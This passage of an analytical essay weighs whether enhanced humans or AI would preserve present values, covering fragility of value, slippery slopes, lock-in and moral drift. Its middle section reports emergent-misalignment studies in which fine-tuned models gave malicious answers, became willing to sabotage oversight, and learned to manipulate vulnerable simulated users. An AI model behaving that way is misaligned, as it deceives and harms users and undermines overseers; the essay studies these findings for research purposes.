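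The formula gives the worst case, so a larger modification might still do no harm. It also leaves out the good that cleverer people could do with the same values, such as curing diseases, which would increase the margin. On the other hand, nobody has measured *L*₁ or *L*₂, and both have to hold over the whole distance, including for kinds of people who have never existed.

An enhancement that makes people more capable probably also raises *L*₂. Suppose *L*₂ starts at 4 and doubles with each standard deviation of intelligence. The possible loss is then 0.5 × 4 × 2ᵈ × *d*, which reaches 10 points at about 1.6 standard deviations, rather than the five it would take if *L*₂ stayed at 4.

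### Why capability makes a fault more expensive

Suppose a guardian cares only about the safety of the people in his charge. Each precaution adds one point of safety but takes away some freedom, which he ignores. The first few precautions hardly restrict anyone, but later ones restrict people more and more, so *s* precautions take away 0.01*s*² points of freedom in total. The true value of his precautions is *s* − 0.01*s*², which is highest at fifty precautions.

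| Precautions he is able to take | Value he produces | Best he could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 200 | −200 | 25 |

His values are the same on every line. As long as he can take at most fifty precautions, he does exactly what someone with the right values would do, so nobody could discover the fault by watching him.

People with slightly different values do not always come into conflict like this when they gain power. Suppose Ann's and Ben's scores for any outcome within their reach never differ by more than *e* points. If Ben decides alone, Ann loses at most 2*e* compared with deciding herself, because by her scores he can overrate his favourite outcome by at most *e* and underrate hers by at most *e*. This is true however powerful he is, provided their scores stay that close on every outcome he can reach.

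The guardian's scores differ from the true ones by one point at ten precautions and by 400 points at two hundred. Greater power let him bring about outcomes he had always badly misjudged, rather than corrupting him. So a modified humanity would have to agree with present people, at least roughly, about everything it could do, not only about familiar cases.

### What counts as near

The formula also needs a way to measure *d*. If values depend mainly on genes and brain structure, enhanced humans are close to us and an AI is very far away. If they depend mainly on culture and language, the AI might be closer to us than enhanced humans are.

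Millidge holds the second view about the values people most want to preserve. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), he argues that people absorb far more information from culture than from the rewards their innate drives produce. Human writing contains ideas such as kindness, duty and justice, so a language model that learns from it learns them too. Millidge thinks this makes it much easier to align an AI with such values than with the brain's reward system. He also doesn't think the drives are unique to humans, since other mammals show affection and play.

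Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can learn about human values without having them. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will do next. She may become extremely good at it, but she will not become drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. Humans can predict an angry friend by letting themselves feel a little angry, because their brains work like the friend's. A language model lacks this similarity. Kaarel concedes in a footnote that AI and humanity share a meaningful amount of culture, but still considers creating an AI "a really big step".

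The example of the actress shows that a model could know our values perfectly without sharing them, as an anthropologist may understand a tribe's religion without believing in it. But the comparison fits a model that only predicts text better than one also trained to behave in a certain way. Children learn much of their morality by imitating people and being corrected, and many come to believe in it. Neither side has settled whether training a model to act on a value makes it hold that value.

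The choice of measure also matters for enhanced humans. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company raises an enhanced child in a closed institution. The child differs from present people by 1 unit in machinery (genes and brain) and by 8 in culture (upbringing). A language model differs by 20 units in its machinery and by 3 in the culture it has learned from. If machinery and culture count equally, the child is 4.5 units away from us and the model 11.5. If machinery counts for a tenth of the total, the child is 7.3 units away and the model 4.7. Kaarel's individual version covers only people who grow up in "somewhat modified societies", so it does not apply to a child raised this way.

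A measure of a modification's size is useful only if people can check it beforehand, as they can with the number of genes they edit or the amount of retraining they do. A defender of the smoothness premise can always make it true by calling a modification large whenever it changes values a lot, but then nobody could tell in advance which modifications were small.

### Changing genes and brains

Many genes affect more than one trait, which biologists call pleiotropy. In a 2018 analysis of the genomes of about 270,000 people, Jeanne Savage and colleagues found that genetic variants associated with higher intelligence also tended to be associated with a lower risk of ADHD and schizophrenia and a higher chance of autism. Parents who chose embryos for intelligence would therefore also change other aspects of their children's minds, though perhaps mostly in ways they would welcome.

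Bad data can also make selection favour the wrong trait. The commenter who could accept one psychopath in a hundred enhanced people expects the share to reach ten in a hundred only if many people in the genetic studies cheated on their tests or misreported their results. Suppose test scores reflect both ability and willingness to cheat, with willingness to cheat counting a fifth as much, and the two traits are unrelated. Selecting for scores five standard deviations above average would then raise ability by about 4.9 standard deviations and willingness to cheat by about 1. The average enhanced child would be more willing to cheat than five in six people today, even though the scores seemed an excellent measure of ability.

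Selecting farm animals for one trait can affect how they treat one another. When breeders choose the individual hens that lay the most eggs, they may be choosing those that bully their cage-mates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead selected hens from the cages that did best as groups. Annual mortality in his line fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent within a few generations. Hens don't have values in the sense that matters here, but the example suggests that the first function could be steep in both good and bad directions. It also suggests that a project to create brilliant individuals should check how they get on with other people.

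Selection can also take a trait far beyond anything in the original population. Researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for its oil content in 1896, starting from a variety with about 5 per cent oil. After a hundred generations, the selected line had about 20 per cent. Nobody could have discovered the side effects of so much oil by studying the original plants, since none of them had it. Genetic studies of living people and surveys of intelligence and altruism are limited in the same way.

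Kaarel expects the gene pool to limit human enhancement, because it contains a finite number of variants that increase intelligence, and writing a new and better learning algorithm into the genome would be very hard. Another participant in the discussion estimates that people can currently use only about 20 per cent of what determines IQ, so parents could shift their children's traits but not set them precisely. This limited control was Millidge's complaint, but it also means that much of what forms a person would stay the same, which the continuity argument requires.

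A change to the brain can alter what people want even if doctors intended it for something else. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that, among 3,090 patients, compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour affected 17 per cent of those taking such drugs and 7 per cent of the others. Patients are often horrified by their behaviour, so the drugs may have given them new cravings without changing their values. The evidence still fits the smoothness premise only in part, because most patients had no such problem but a substantial minority did.

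Greater intelligence might change values more directly. Millidge describes moral rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for people who can't work out exactly when stealing would benefit them. He suggests that AIs with enough computing power might calculate every case and have no need for values as moral philosophers understand them. The same could apply to sufficiently enhanced people. But the lost-wallet experiment suggests that many people dislike being thieves even when they would gain and nobody is watching. Someone who cares about honesty for its own sake has no reason to give it up just because they can better calculate what they would gain by stealing. Honesty may be more at risk in later generations, if clever parents no longer saw any reason to teach it.

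A commenter under Kaarel's reply proposes looking for such effects in existing people. Puberty changes people's drives considerably within a few years. If intelligence makes goals develop in stranger ways, then cleverer people's values should change more between childhood and adulthood, and studying twins might show how much of this is genetic. Such a study could cover only the normal range of intelligence, but the first steps of a gradual modification would fall within that range.

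### Narrow training with broad effects

The first function is far easier to test on AI than on people, because researchers can copy a language model, retrain one copy and compare it with the other. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a fairly small set of 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws.

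The retrained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. On eight such questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

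*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect outside programming. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. In every field, this produced broad misalignment on a set of 44 test prompts, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

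Wang and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity before and after retraining. They found several patterns that correspond to kinds of character, including one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The bad advice seems to have moved the models towards a character they had already learned from human writing. Training on just 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

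The effect has limits. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on wrong answers written by humans caused broad misalignment only if the retrained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that training on even the most popular chemistry answers from a public question site caused some misalignment, and training on the answers readers had voted down most caused more.

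Other experiments help show which changes are dangerous. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and trained models on bad answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. So a model trained as a bad medical tutor was more likely to misbehave as a sports tutor than when summarising a medical text. Training on good answers from almost any of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero.

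Askin and colleagues also used misaligned models as teachers for copies of the original model. In one version, the student wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability that it would have produced the same words. The student still became misaligned. Inspecting the training text would not have revealed the danger, because none of it came from the teacher.

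These modifications were small by some measures and large by another. A few thousand examples are very little compared with GPT-4o's earlier training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning misaligned every model tested, although only 7 to 27 per cent of the internal features changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. By these measures, the first function is very steep in some directions. The modification was large, and the result is less surprising, if we measure it by what kind of character would give such answers. But researchers recognised that this measure mattered only after the models had behaved badly.

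Even the training method can matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a comparison of two methods for training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code. One method adjusts a small set of added parameters, and the other can adjust all of them. Only the first moved the model towards the misaligned character. So the number of parameters a method can change is a poor guide to how much it will change a model's conduct.

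It is less clear that the models' values changed. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers but still described themselves as aligned. As with the Parkinson's patients, these models' conduct no longer matched their description of themselves. People affected by a harmful answer may not care whether the answer or the self-description reflects the model's real values.

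These experiments are evidence against the smoothness premise as Kaarel words it, because the premise is about entities in general. They are weaker evidence about humans. People can usually keep a bad habit within limits. A poker player can bluff every night without becoming a liar at home, because he understands that bluffing is part of the game. Similarly, the models that wrote insecure code for a class did not become malicious. A closer human parallel would be children whose teachers trained them to deceive people who trusted them, and we should not be confident that those children would deceive people only in the classroom.

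### The fragility of value

The second function maps values to outcomes, and Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that it is extremely steep. He claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in reliable detail. Under this thesis, known as the fragility of value, strongly pursuing slightly wrong values leads to outcomes with little or no value. In his best-known example, a civilization with every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. A civilization that didn't value consciousness might be busy and successful, but with nobody in it who feels anything.

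Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), reconstructs the reasoning behind this claim. Two sets of values may agree closely on a limited range of familiar choices. But a very powerful agent searches a much larger range for whatever scores highest by its own values, and over that range the agreement may disappear. The outcome it ranks highest might then be no better, by the other set of values, than one picked at random. The guardian is a simple case of this problem, which writers on AI call extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

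Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that values have to be exactly right. The argument needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. If it never breaks down, the result about Ann and Ben applies and even extreme power does little harm. Yudkowsky's examples also remove a whole value, such as consciousness, and it isn't obvious that small errors usually do. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Katja Grace's objection that one could also call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a face. Yet programs trained on photographs to generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose.

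Grace is right that a system that learns from many examples is unlikely to miss something that appears in nearly all of them. But a face generator that learns this way is designed to produce typical faces. A program that searches for the image that a face detector scores highest may find one that no human would take for a face. Fragility is therefore a greater danger for agents that push an outcome to an extreme than for agents that imitate ordinary good conduct.

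More intelligence will not necessarily correct the error. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky observes that reality "hits back" at someone with a false belief, because her predictions fail. Nothing similar happens to someone whose values are wrong in cases she has never faced. An enhanced person might therefore become much better at learning how the world works but no better at noticing that she is pursuing the wrong thing.

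### Other people as near-misses

Carlsmith's main point is that this argument applies to humans as well as AI, because it covers any difference in values, however small, and humans differ from one another. He says some of his friends would be happy with a universe that repeats the best experiences, or with a life of bliss in a machine that has no contact with reality. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost their value. If those friends would still hold these views after reflection, then they are to Yudkowsky what a paperclip maximizer (an AI that wants to turn the whole universe into paperclips) is to everyone else.

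Agreement about everyday morality does little to ensure agreement in extreme cases. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to trains that share the same track through the middle of a city and then go to opposite ends of the region. Utilitarians, religious believers and libertarians all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they would want someone who could rearrange the galaxies to do very different things. Even two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might each regard the other's ideal universe as a waste. Selfishness makes this worse, since two people who each want everything for themselves are completely opposed even though they have the same kind of value.

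Carlsmith extends the argument to a single person, whose values may change slightly after she reads a book or falls in love. If every small difference is fatal, she can't trust her future self with the universe either, and the only safe ruler is her present self. He says the premises tend towards this conclusion, but he doesn't accept it. He thinks a great many humans with such power would produce a far better outcome than a universe of paperclips.

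An opponent of AI who relies on fragility therefore has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to humans. One possible explanation is that most people would reach nearly the same values if they reflected well enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and surveys of moral disagreement across countries do little to support it.

A better explanation is that many people's values refer to one another. A parent who wants her son to have a good life usually wants him to get much of what he wants for himself, rather than her idea of a good life at any cost. If she became all-powerful and kept this wish, he might still do well even if her tastes were quite different from his. But this depends on her wish surviving the change, and it doesn't protect anyone whose wishes she doesn't care about.

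People could also avoid the problem by dividing resources. If Ann and Ben can each get nearly everything they want from a thousandth of the resources, they have little reason to fight over the rest. This fails if someone wants as much as possible of something, or cares what others do with their share. For example, if Ann and Ben each had a galaxy, Ben might still object if he believed that people were being tortured in Ann's.

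### Whether humans come "pre-aligned"

Yudkowsky also calls humans "pre-aligned", and his case for enhancing them depends on this. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the book's website, gives further reasons for the claim: humans can usually follow one another's reasoning, and they have some chance of telling who is really kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. The claim seems at first hard to reconcile with the fragility of value. If a tiny error in an AI's values would ruin the future, the ordinary differences between decent people might ruin it too.

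The formula shows how both claims could be true. Fragility means that *L*₂ is enormous for an agent that can remake the universe as it likes. The enhanced researchers in *Why would making humans smarter help?* would not have that power, and their colleagues could object to what they did. For them, *L*₂ might be low enough for shared human decency to suffice. They would also be much closer to us than an AI would be, if distance is measured by similarity of brains and emotions.

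But limited power could make an AI's faults less dangerous in the same way. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that people don't have to build AIs whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue with extreme force. He agrees that alien motivations would be a serious problem in an AI that did pursue its goals with such force, and adds that human-like motivations with minor flaws could be one too. An AI with strange motivations might still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, the case for enhanced humans needs more than the fragility of value. It also needs evidence that humans are easier to keep within limits than AIs, and Millidge gives several reasons to think they are harder.

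Carlsmith suggests that much of the alignment problem is about the balance of power. Thanks to laws, incentives and mutual restraint, humans have not had to find out what any one of them would do as ruler of the universe. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a similar point about population growth. Each new person has slightly different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, but hardly anyone thinks they would be better off if the world had only 800 million people. The commenter concludes that an argument against adding powerful AIs is flawed if it would also apply to babies.

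Babies grow up among people who can restrain them and with whom they will need to trade, but a very powerful AI or a very enhanced human may not. Carlsmith adds that dividing power among many agents isn't enough by itself to protect humans. A world in which different AIs want staples, thumb-tacks and paperclips has no dictator, but humans would do badly in it unless someone with real power cared about them.

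Limits on the enhanced researchers' power would not limit the superintelligence they designed. If they gave it their own values, the fragility argument would apply to them as much as to anyone. To avoid this, they would have to design it to follow something other than their present values, or to leave people able to correct it. Their decency would still matter a great deal, because they would have to choose one of these designs over one that shaped the universe to their own preferences.

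## Many small modifications and the standard they are judged by

The limit on how much harm a modification can do applies to each modification separately. If a population changes a hundred times, the total harm depends largely on whether the changes go in the same direction.

### How steps add up

Suppose each step moves a population's values by a distance *s*. If every step goes the same way, *n* steps end *ns* from the start. If each step goes in an independent random direction, the steps partly cancel out, and *n* steps typically end about *s*√*n* from the start. After 100 steps, the first series is 100*s* away and the second about 10*s*. If values can acceptably move up to 20*s* from the start, the random series is probably still acceptable, while the other stopped being acceptable after 20 steps.

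When changes to values are mostly random but have a slight consistent bias, the bias matters more as the changes accumulate. Suppose each step has size *s*, and on average a tenth of it goes in the same direction. After 100 steps, the bias has moved values by 10*s*, about as far as the random part has. After 10,000 steps, the bias has moved them by 1,000*s*, and the random part by only about 100*s*. A bias too small to notice in any one generation can therefore determine where a long series ends.

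Selecting embryos would probably change traits in the same direction each time, because parents in each generation would want much the same traits. In the earlier example of flawed intelligence tests, selecting for scores five standard deviations above average raised willingness to cheat by about one standard deviation. If ten generations each selected for scores half a standard deviation higher, willingness to cheat would rise by about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. Hardly anyone would notice each increase, but the total would still be about one standard deviation.

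Random changes are less dangerous, but people can't count on them to undo themselves, because values can vary in a great many ways. In 1921 the mathematician George Pólya proved that a random walk on a grid is certain to return to its starting point in one or two dimensions, but not in three or more. In three dimensions the chance is about 34 per cent, and it falls as the number of dimensions grows.

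### Judging each step by the one before

A population can judge each step by a fixed reference, the values it held at the start, or by a moving reference, the values it held just before the step. The moving reference comes more naturally because the people deciding on the fiftieth step have the values that the first forty-nine produced.

Scott Alexander tells a story about Gandhi that shows how this can go wrong. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would remove only 1 per cent of his reluctance to kill. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives, so Gandhi accepts. He then gets the same offer again and again.

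Suppose Gandhi is willing, at every stage, to lose another 5 per cent of his original reluctance to murder but no more. At first he plans to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he has only 95 per cent of his original reluctance, and 90 per cent seems fine to him. After twenty rounds of this reasoning, he has $100 million and no objection to murder. Nobody has deceived him, and every pill he took was acceptable by the values he held at the time.

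If Gandhi foresees all this, he should compare taking no pills with taking a hundred, and refuse the first. But then he gives up $5 million he could have had at almost no risk. Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit to a limit in advance, for example by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on options that stand out. Five is arbitrary, but it stands out once Gandhi has sworn to stop there.

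The fence works only if the later Gandhi still cares about his possessions and the friend has not been taking the pills too. Humanity would find the second condition hard to meet, because if everyone's values change together, nobody with the original values is left to enforce the limit.

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law review article on slippery slopes by Rizzo and Whitman, discusses the objection that such arguments treat people as automata, when in fact they can refuse the bad step when they reach it. Gandhi's story is a good counterexample, because his later selves are free to refuse but no longer want to. Alexander argues more generally that a slope is slippery when a step affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later steps. A drug that alters temperament does this, unlike most new bridges.

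The objection Rizzo and Whitman call presentism is harder to answer. The people who take the last step must find it desirable, so why should today's view count for more than theirs? Alexander's story doesn't help, because he chose a change that is obviously for the worse. Suppose the English gentleman of 1800 had a hundred conversations about marriage, and each made him 1 per cent less sure that wives should obey their husbands. By his original values, the result would be very bad. If he had sworn to stop after five conversations, he would have gone on believing in coverture.

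### Whether people notice gradual change

The standard people judge by may shift without their realising it. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed participants a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6 per cent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning them about the effect nor paying them to be consistent prevented it.

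Moral judgements changed in the same way. Levari and colleagues asked people to act as an ethics committee and decide which research proposals to allow. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the dot experiment, when the researchers instead made blue dots more common, people counted fewer shades as blue.

If people's idea of wrongdoing also expands when wrongdoing becomes rarer and narrows when it becomes more common, they may miss both improvement and decline in their society. Expansion can be reasonable, as when a hospital with few serious cases treats sprained ankles sooner. But a court should not convict more defendants whose guilt is doubtful just because there are fewer thieves. Because its own impressions are unreliable, a population that wants to know how far its values have moved needs to ask each generation about exactly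 the same cases and keep the answers.

The best-known experiment on gradual wrongdoing is weaker evidence than it once seemed. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in jars that each held about $10 in pennies. Participants earned 4 per cent of each estimate they approved. Each approval had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was badly wrong. In one group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the other, they stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same estimates, the first group approved 52 per cent of them and the second 24 per cent. In a second study, people who had seen the gradual rise later made higher estimates themselves, averaging $11.14 against $10.23.

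A Harvard investigation later concluded that Francesca Gino, the first author, had committed research misconduct in four other papers, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data. Those findings do not establish whether this paper's data are sound, so relying on the data would be unwise. Even if they are sound, the first group may have been less well informed rather than more tolerant of cheating, because the second group had seen ten accurate estimates and so had a better idea of what $10 looked like. In 2015 David Welsh and colleagues reported a similar effect on people's own conduct. Their participants were more likely to cheat for a large reward if smaller temptations had led up to it.

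### Anchoring people to their past values

A fixed reference would have stopped Gandhi, but it may hold people back when circumstances change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a related cost in a mathematical model of people with personal AI assistants. A person's values are a point *V*, and the assistant's estimate of them, based on the person's past, is another point *M*. A third point, *E*, represents the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions. For one person with one assistant, the rates of change are:

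*dV*/*dt* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

*dM*/*dt* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

The assistant pulls the person back towards their past values with strength *α*, and experience pulls them towards *E* with strength *w*. The assistant updates its estimate at rate *λ*. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but admit that the term is not standard and that *α* may be better seen as a type of influence.

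If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, the person ends up behind it by (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*). The table applies the equations to three strengths of anchor, with the other settings at their defaults (*w* = 0.05, *λ* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.002). The last column assumes that *E* jumps once and then stays still, and leaves out the first few steps of the recovery.

| Strength of the anchor (*α*) | Distance behind a steadily moving *E* | Steps for the remaining gap to halve after a sudden change |
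|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 89 |

The model measures welfare by how close both the person and the assistant are to *E*. The assistant's closeness counts because the person delegates tasks to it. By the paper's monotonicity theorem, when *E* moves steadily, the total error always increases with the anchor strength *α*, so any fixed strength above zero adds error. A stronger anchor leaves both the person and the assistant further behind *E*. The person still uses the assistant just as much, because use depends on the gap between the two, which is *v*/*λ* at any anchor strength.

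Simulations of 1,000 people with assistants gave similar results. Welfare fell as the anchor became stronger. After a large sudden change, people with a weak anchor recovered quickly, while people with a strong one remained badly adapted. The latter also kept using their assistants, because people in the model lose trust only when an assistant disagrees with them, and these assistants were out of date in the same way as their users. Flattery makes this worse. If an assistant's estimate is 0.5 away from someone's values, the person uses it about 29 per cent of the time at the default setting, but 88 per cent of the time if flattery hides nine tenths of the gap's effect.

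The anchor in this model is more like a moving reference with a long memory than a fixed one, because the assistant's estimate slowly follows the person. If the assistant always pulled the person towards their original values, the downside would be much greater. With the default settings, the person's values would move only a third as fast as *E*, and the gap between the two would grow without limit.

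The theorem depends on the assumption that *E* is right, so it is hardly surprising that pulling people away from *E* makes them worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that society can move in a harmful direction, for example by eroding human rights, and that strong ties to past preferences might then protect people. In that case, being 0.24 behind would be better than being 0.04 behind. The theorem therefore shows how much anchoring harms people when social change is good, but not how often social change is good.

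The model also assumes that everyone has an assistant with the same settings, that values respond smoothly to influence without backlash, and that nobody is born or dies. Because of this last assumption, Tomašev and colleagues consider the model reasonable only for periods within one generation, whereas a long series of modifications would span many. The paper does not fit the model to data about real people.

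Its most useful result may be that the extra lag depends on *α*/*λ*, so a strong anchor adds little lag if the assistant updates quickly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the anchor and speeding up the updates whenever a person falls behind *E*. But an assistant would have to know where *E* was, and if it knew which values were right, it would hardly need a reference. They say that in practice it would have to rely on indirect signals.

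### Lock-in

Lock-in means that people can no longer revise a set of values. The failed American constitutional amendment of 1861 would have come close to locking in slavery. Tomašev and colleagues use the term more loosely for the slow recovery in their simulations. In the equations behind the table, the gap keeps halving after a sudden change, so people eventually catch up.

They also describe a version that resists change more, in which institutions and people's values adapt to each other. Assistants slow changes in people's values, which slows changes in institutions and delays the conditions that would have led people to change. If institutions respond to people as strongly as people respond to conditions, society changes at half its natural speed without any anchor, a third with the default anchor and a seventh with the strong one, but it never stops changing.

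Values can be permanently locked in only if people lose the ability or the wish to change them. A government whose police and soldiers were obedient machines might never have to give way to protesters. A population might select its children for contentment until nobody wanted to question anything. A powerful group could lock in present values by the first method if it made them the final standard and enforced them. Anyone who thinks those values contain a grave error, such as our treatment of farmed animals, has reason to fear this even if they admire most of the others.

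A moving reference doesn't prevent lock-in either. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a state that people cannot leave. Each generation would be right to think its own step fairly safe, but the chance of reaching such a state is about 10 per cent over a hundred steps and 63 per cent over a thousand.

### Learning from moral change in the past

An AI might avoid making the values of one period permanent if it could learn how values change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for this ability. They used texts from 1221 to 2022 to train two language models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. These models stand in for the people of their time. The researchers described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions.

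In the first of three tasks, an AI has to keep up with values as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to come close to the values of later centuries that it has not seen. In the third, the AI learns from the simulated people, and its answers are then used to retrain them. The test measures whether the people's values move towards those of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues compared realigning the AI to each new century with projecting past changes forward, and neither was clearly better. On the second task, realigning scored 31.7 and the best form of projection 31.3 with one training method, but with another method projection scored 29.5 and realigning 23.3. The simplest form of projection never came first. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their models may not reflect historical values well. The texts are also almost entirely in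 English.

The texts show why projecting trends is risky. Their religious content peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth, so someone projecting the trend forward from 1550 would have wrongly expected religious content to keep rising.

More seriously, the tests count closeness to later values as progress. This scoring assumes that later values are better, although Qiu and colleagues say they avoided assuming any direction of moral progress. An AI in 1900 that predicted the rise of fascism and adopted its values early would have scored well on the following decades. *ProgressGym* treats later values as right, much as the model of personal assistants treats *E* as right. Both could help an AI keep up with changes in values, but not decide whether to resist them.

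Qiu later studied whether lock-in is already happening. In 2025 he and other colleagues reported that the diversity of what users wrote in conversations with GPT models fell suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. They thought this was consistent with a loop in which models learn people's beliefs and then reinforce them. Changes in who was using the models, or for what, might also explain some of the drop. A loss of diversity would matter even if the average view stayed the same, because people who disagree are often the first to notice a mistake.

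### AI that changes the values it serves

An AI that serves people's current values may also change them. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent for at least two months. The second effect seems welcome, so influence isn't bad in itself.

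The danger is that an AI may gain by making people easier to satisfy. Suppose a woman rates an evening with a novel at 6 out of 10 and an evening of angry videos at 2. After a month of angry videos, she would rate them at 9 and the novel at 1. A system that recommends the videos has made her evenings much worse by her original values, but has done very well by her later ones. If its designers reward it for her future ratings, they are rewarding it for changing her values.

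In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues formally compared eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each either allowed undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious. Using only the woman's original ratings, for instance, would prevent the manipulation but also count against an AI that helped her discover a love of opera. The researchers concluded that there might be no straightforward solution.

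Later that year Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate them. When only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving well with nearly everyone else. The training rewarded approval rather than changes to anyone's values, and the users were not real people. But the experiment suggests that a survey of the average user might miss the effect entirely.

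One proposal is to remove the AI's motive to prevent changes to its values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is indifferent to having its values updated. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps its present goals and only 4 if people give it new ones. It would normally have a reason to stop them. If its designers add 6 points whenever an update takes place, it gains nothing by preventing the update or by causing it. After an update, the agent pursues its new goals as fully as it pursued the old ones.

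An agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals would be an improvement over one that manipulates people into giving it easier goals. But the indifference covers only the kinds of update its designers provided for, and only the agent's own goals. The agent might still change people's values as a side effect of its work, as television changed family life, and it would have no reason to avoid doing so.

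### Progress mixed with drift

Perhaps some drift is tolerable if values also improve. *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, a 2010 LessWrong post, started a short discussion of this by asking whether there is any evidence that past changes in values were mostly progress, other than the fact that modern values look good when judged by modern values. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

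One commenter could not believe that the changes were pure progress, because our moral intuitions came from evolution, our moral training depended on which cultures happened to succeed, and ethical philosophy had not moved steadily toward agreement. Another replied that nobody had claimed the progress was pure, and that a mixture of progress and drift would still be a net improvement unless something special about the starting point made drift harmful overall. The first commenter agreed, but added that some people worry that drift could eventually reverse an agent's goals unless it is completely suppressed.

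Whether the second commenter is right depends on how harm grows as values get further from the ideal. Suppose the harm is proportional to *D*², where *D* is the distance from the ideal. Each step brings values closer by *p* and also moves them a distance *s* in a random sideways direction. After one step, the squared distance is (*D* − *p*)² + *s*², so the step reduces harm only if 2*Dp* − *p*² is greater than *s*². If *s* is 1, *p* must be at least about 0.025 when *D* is 20, but about 0.27, more than ten times as much, when *D* is 2.

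Drift can matter even if the starting point isn't perfect, but the better the starting point is, the more progress people need to make up for the drift. This is awkward for the continuity argument, because someone who believes present values are pretty good has more reason to worry about drift than someone who thinks they are terrible.

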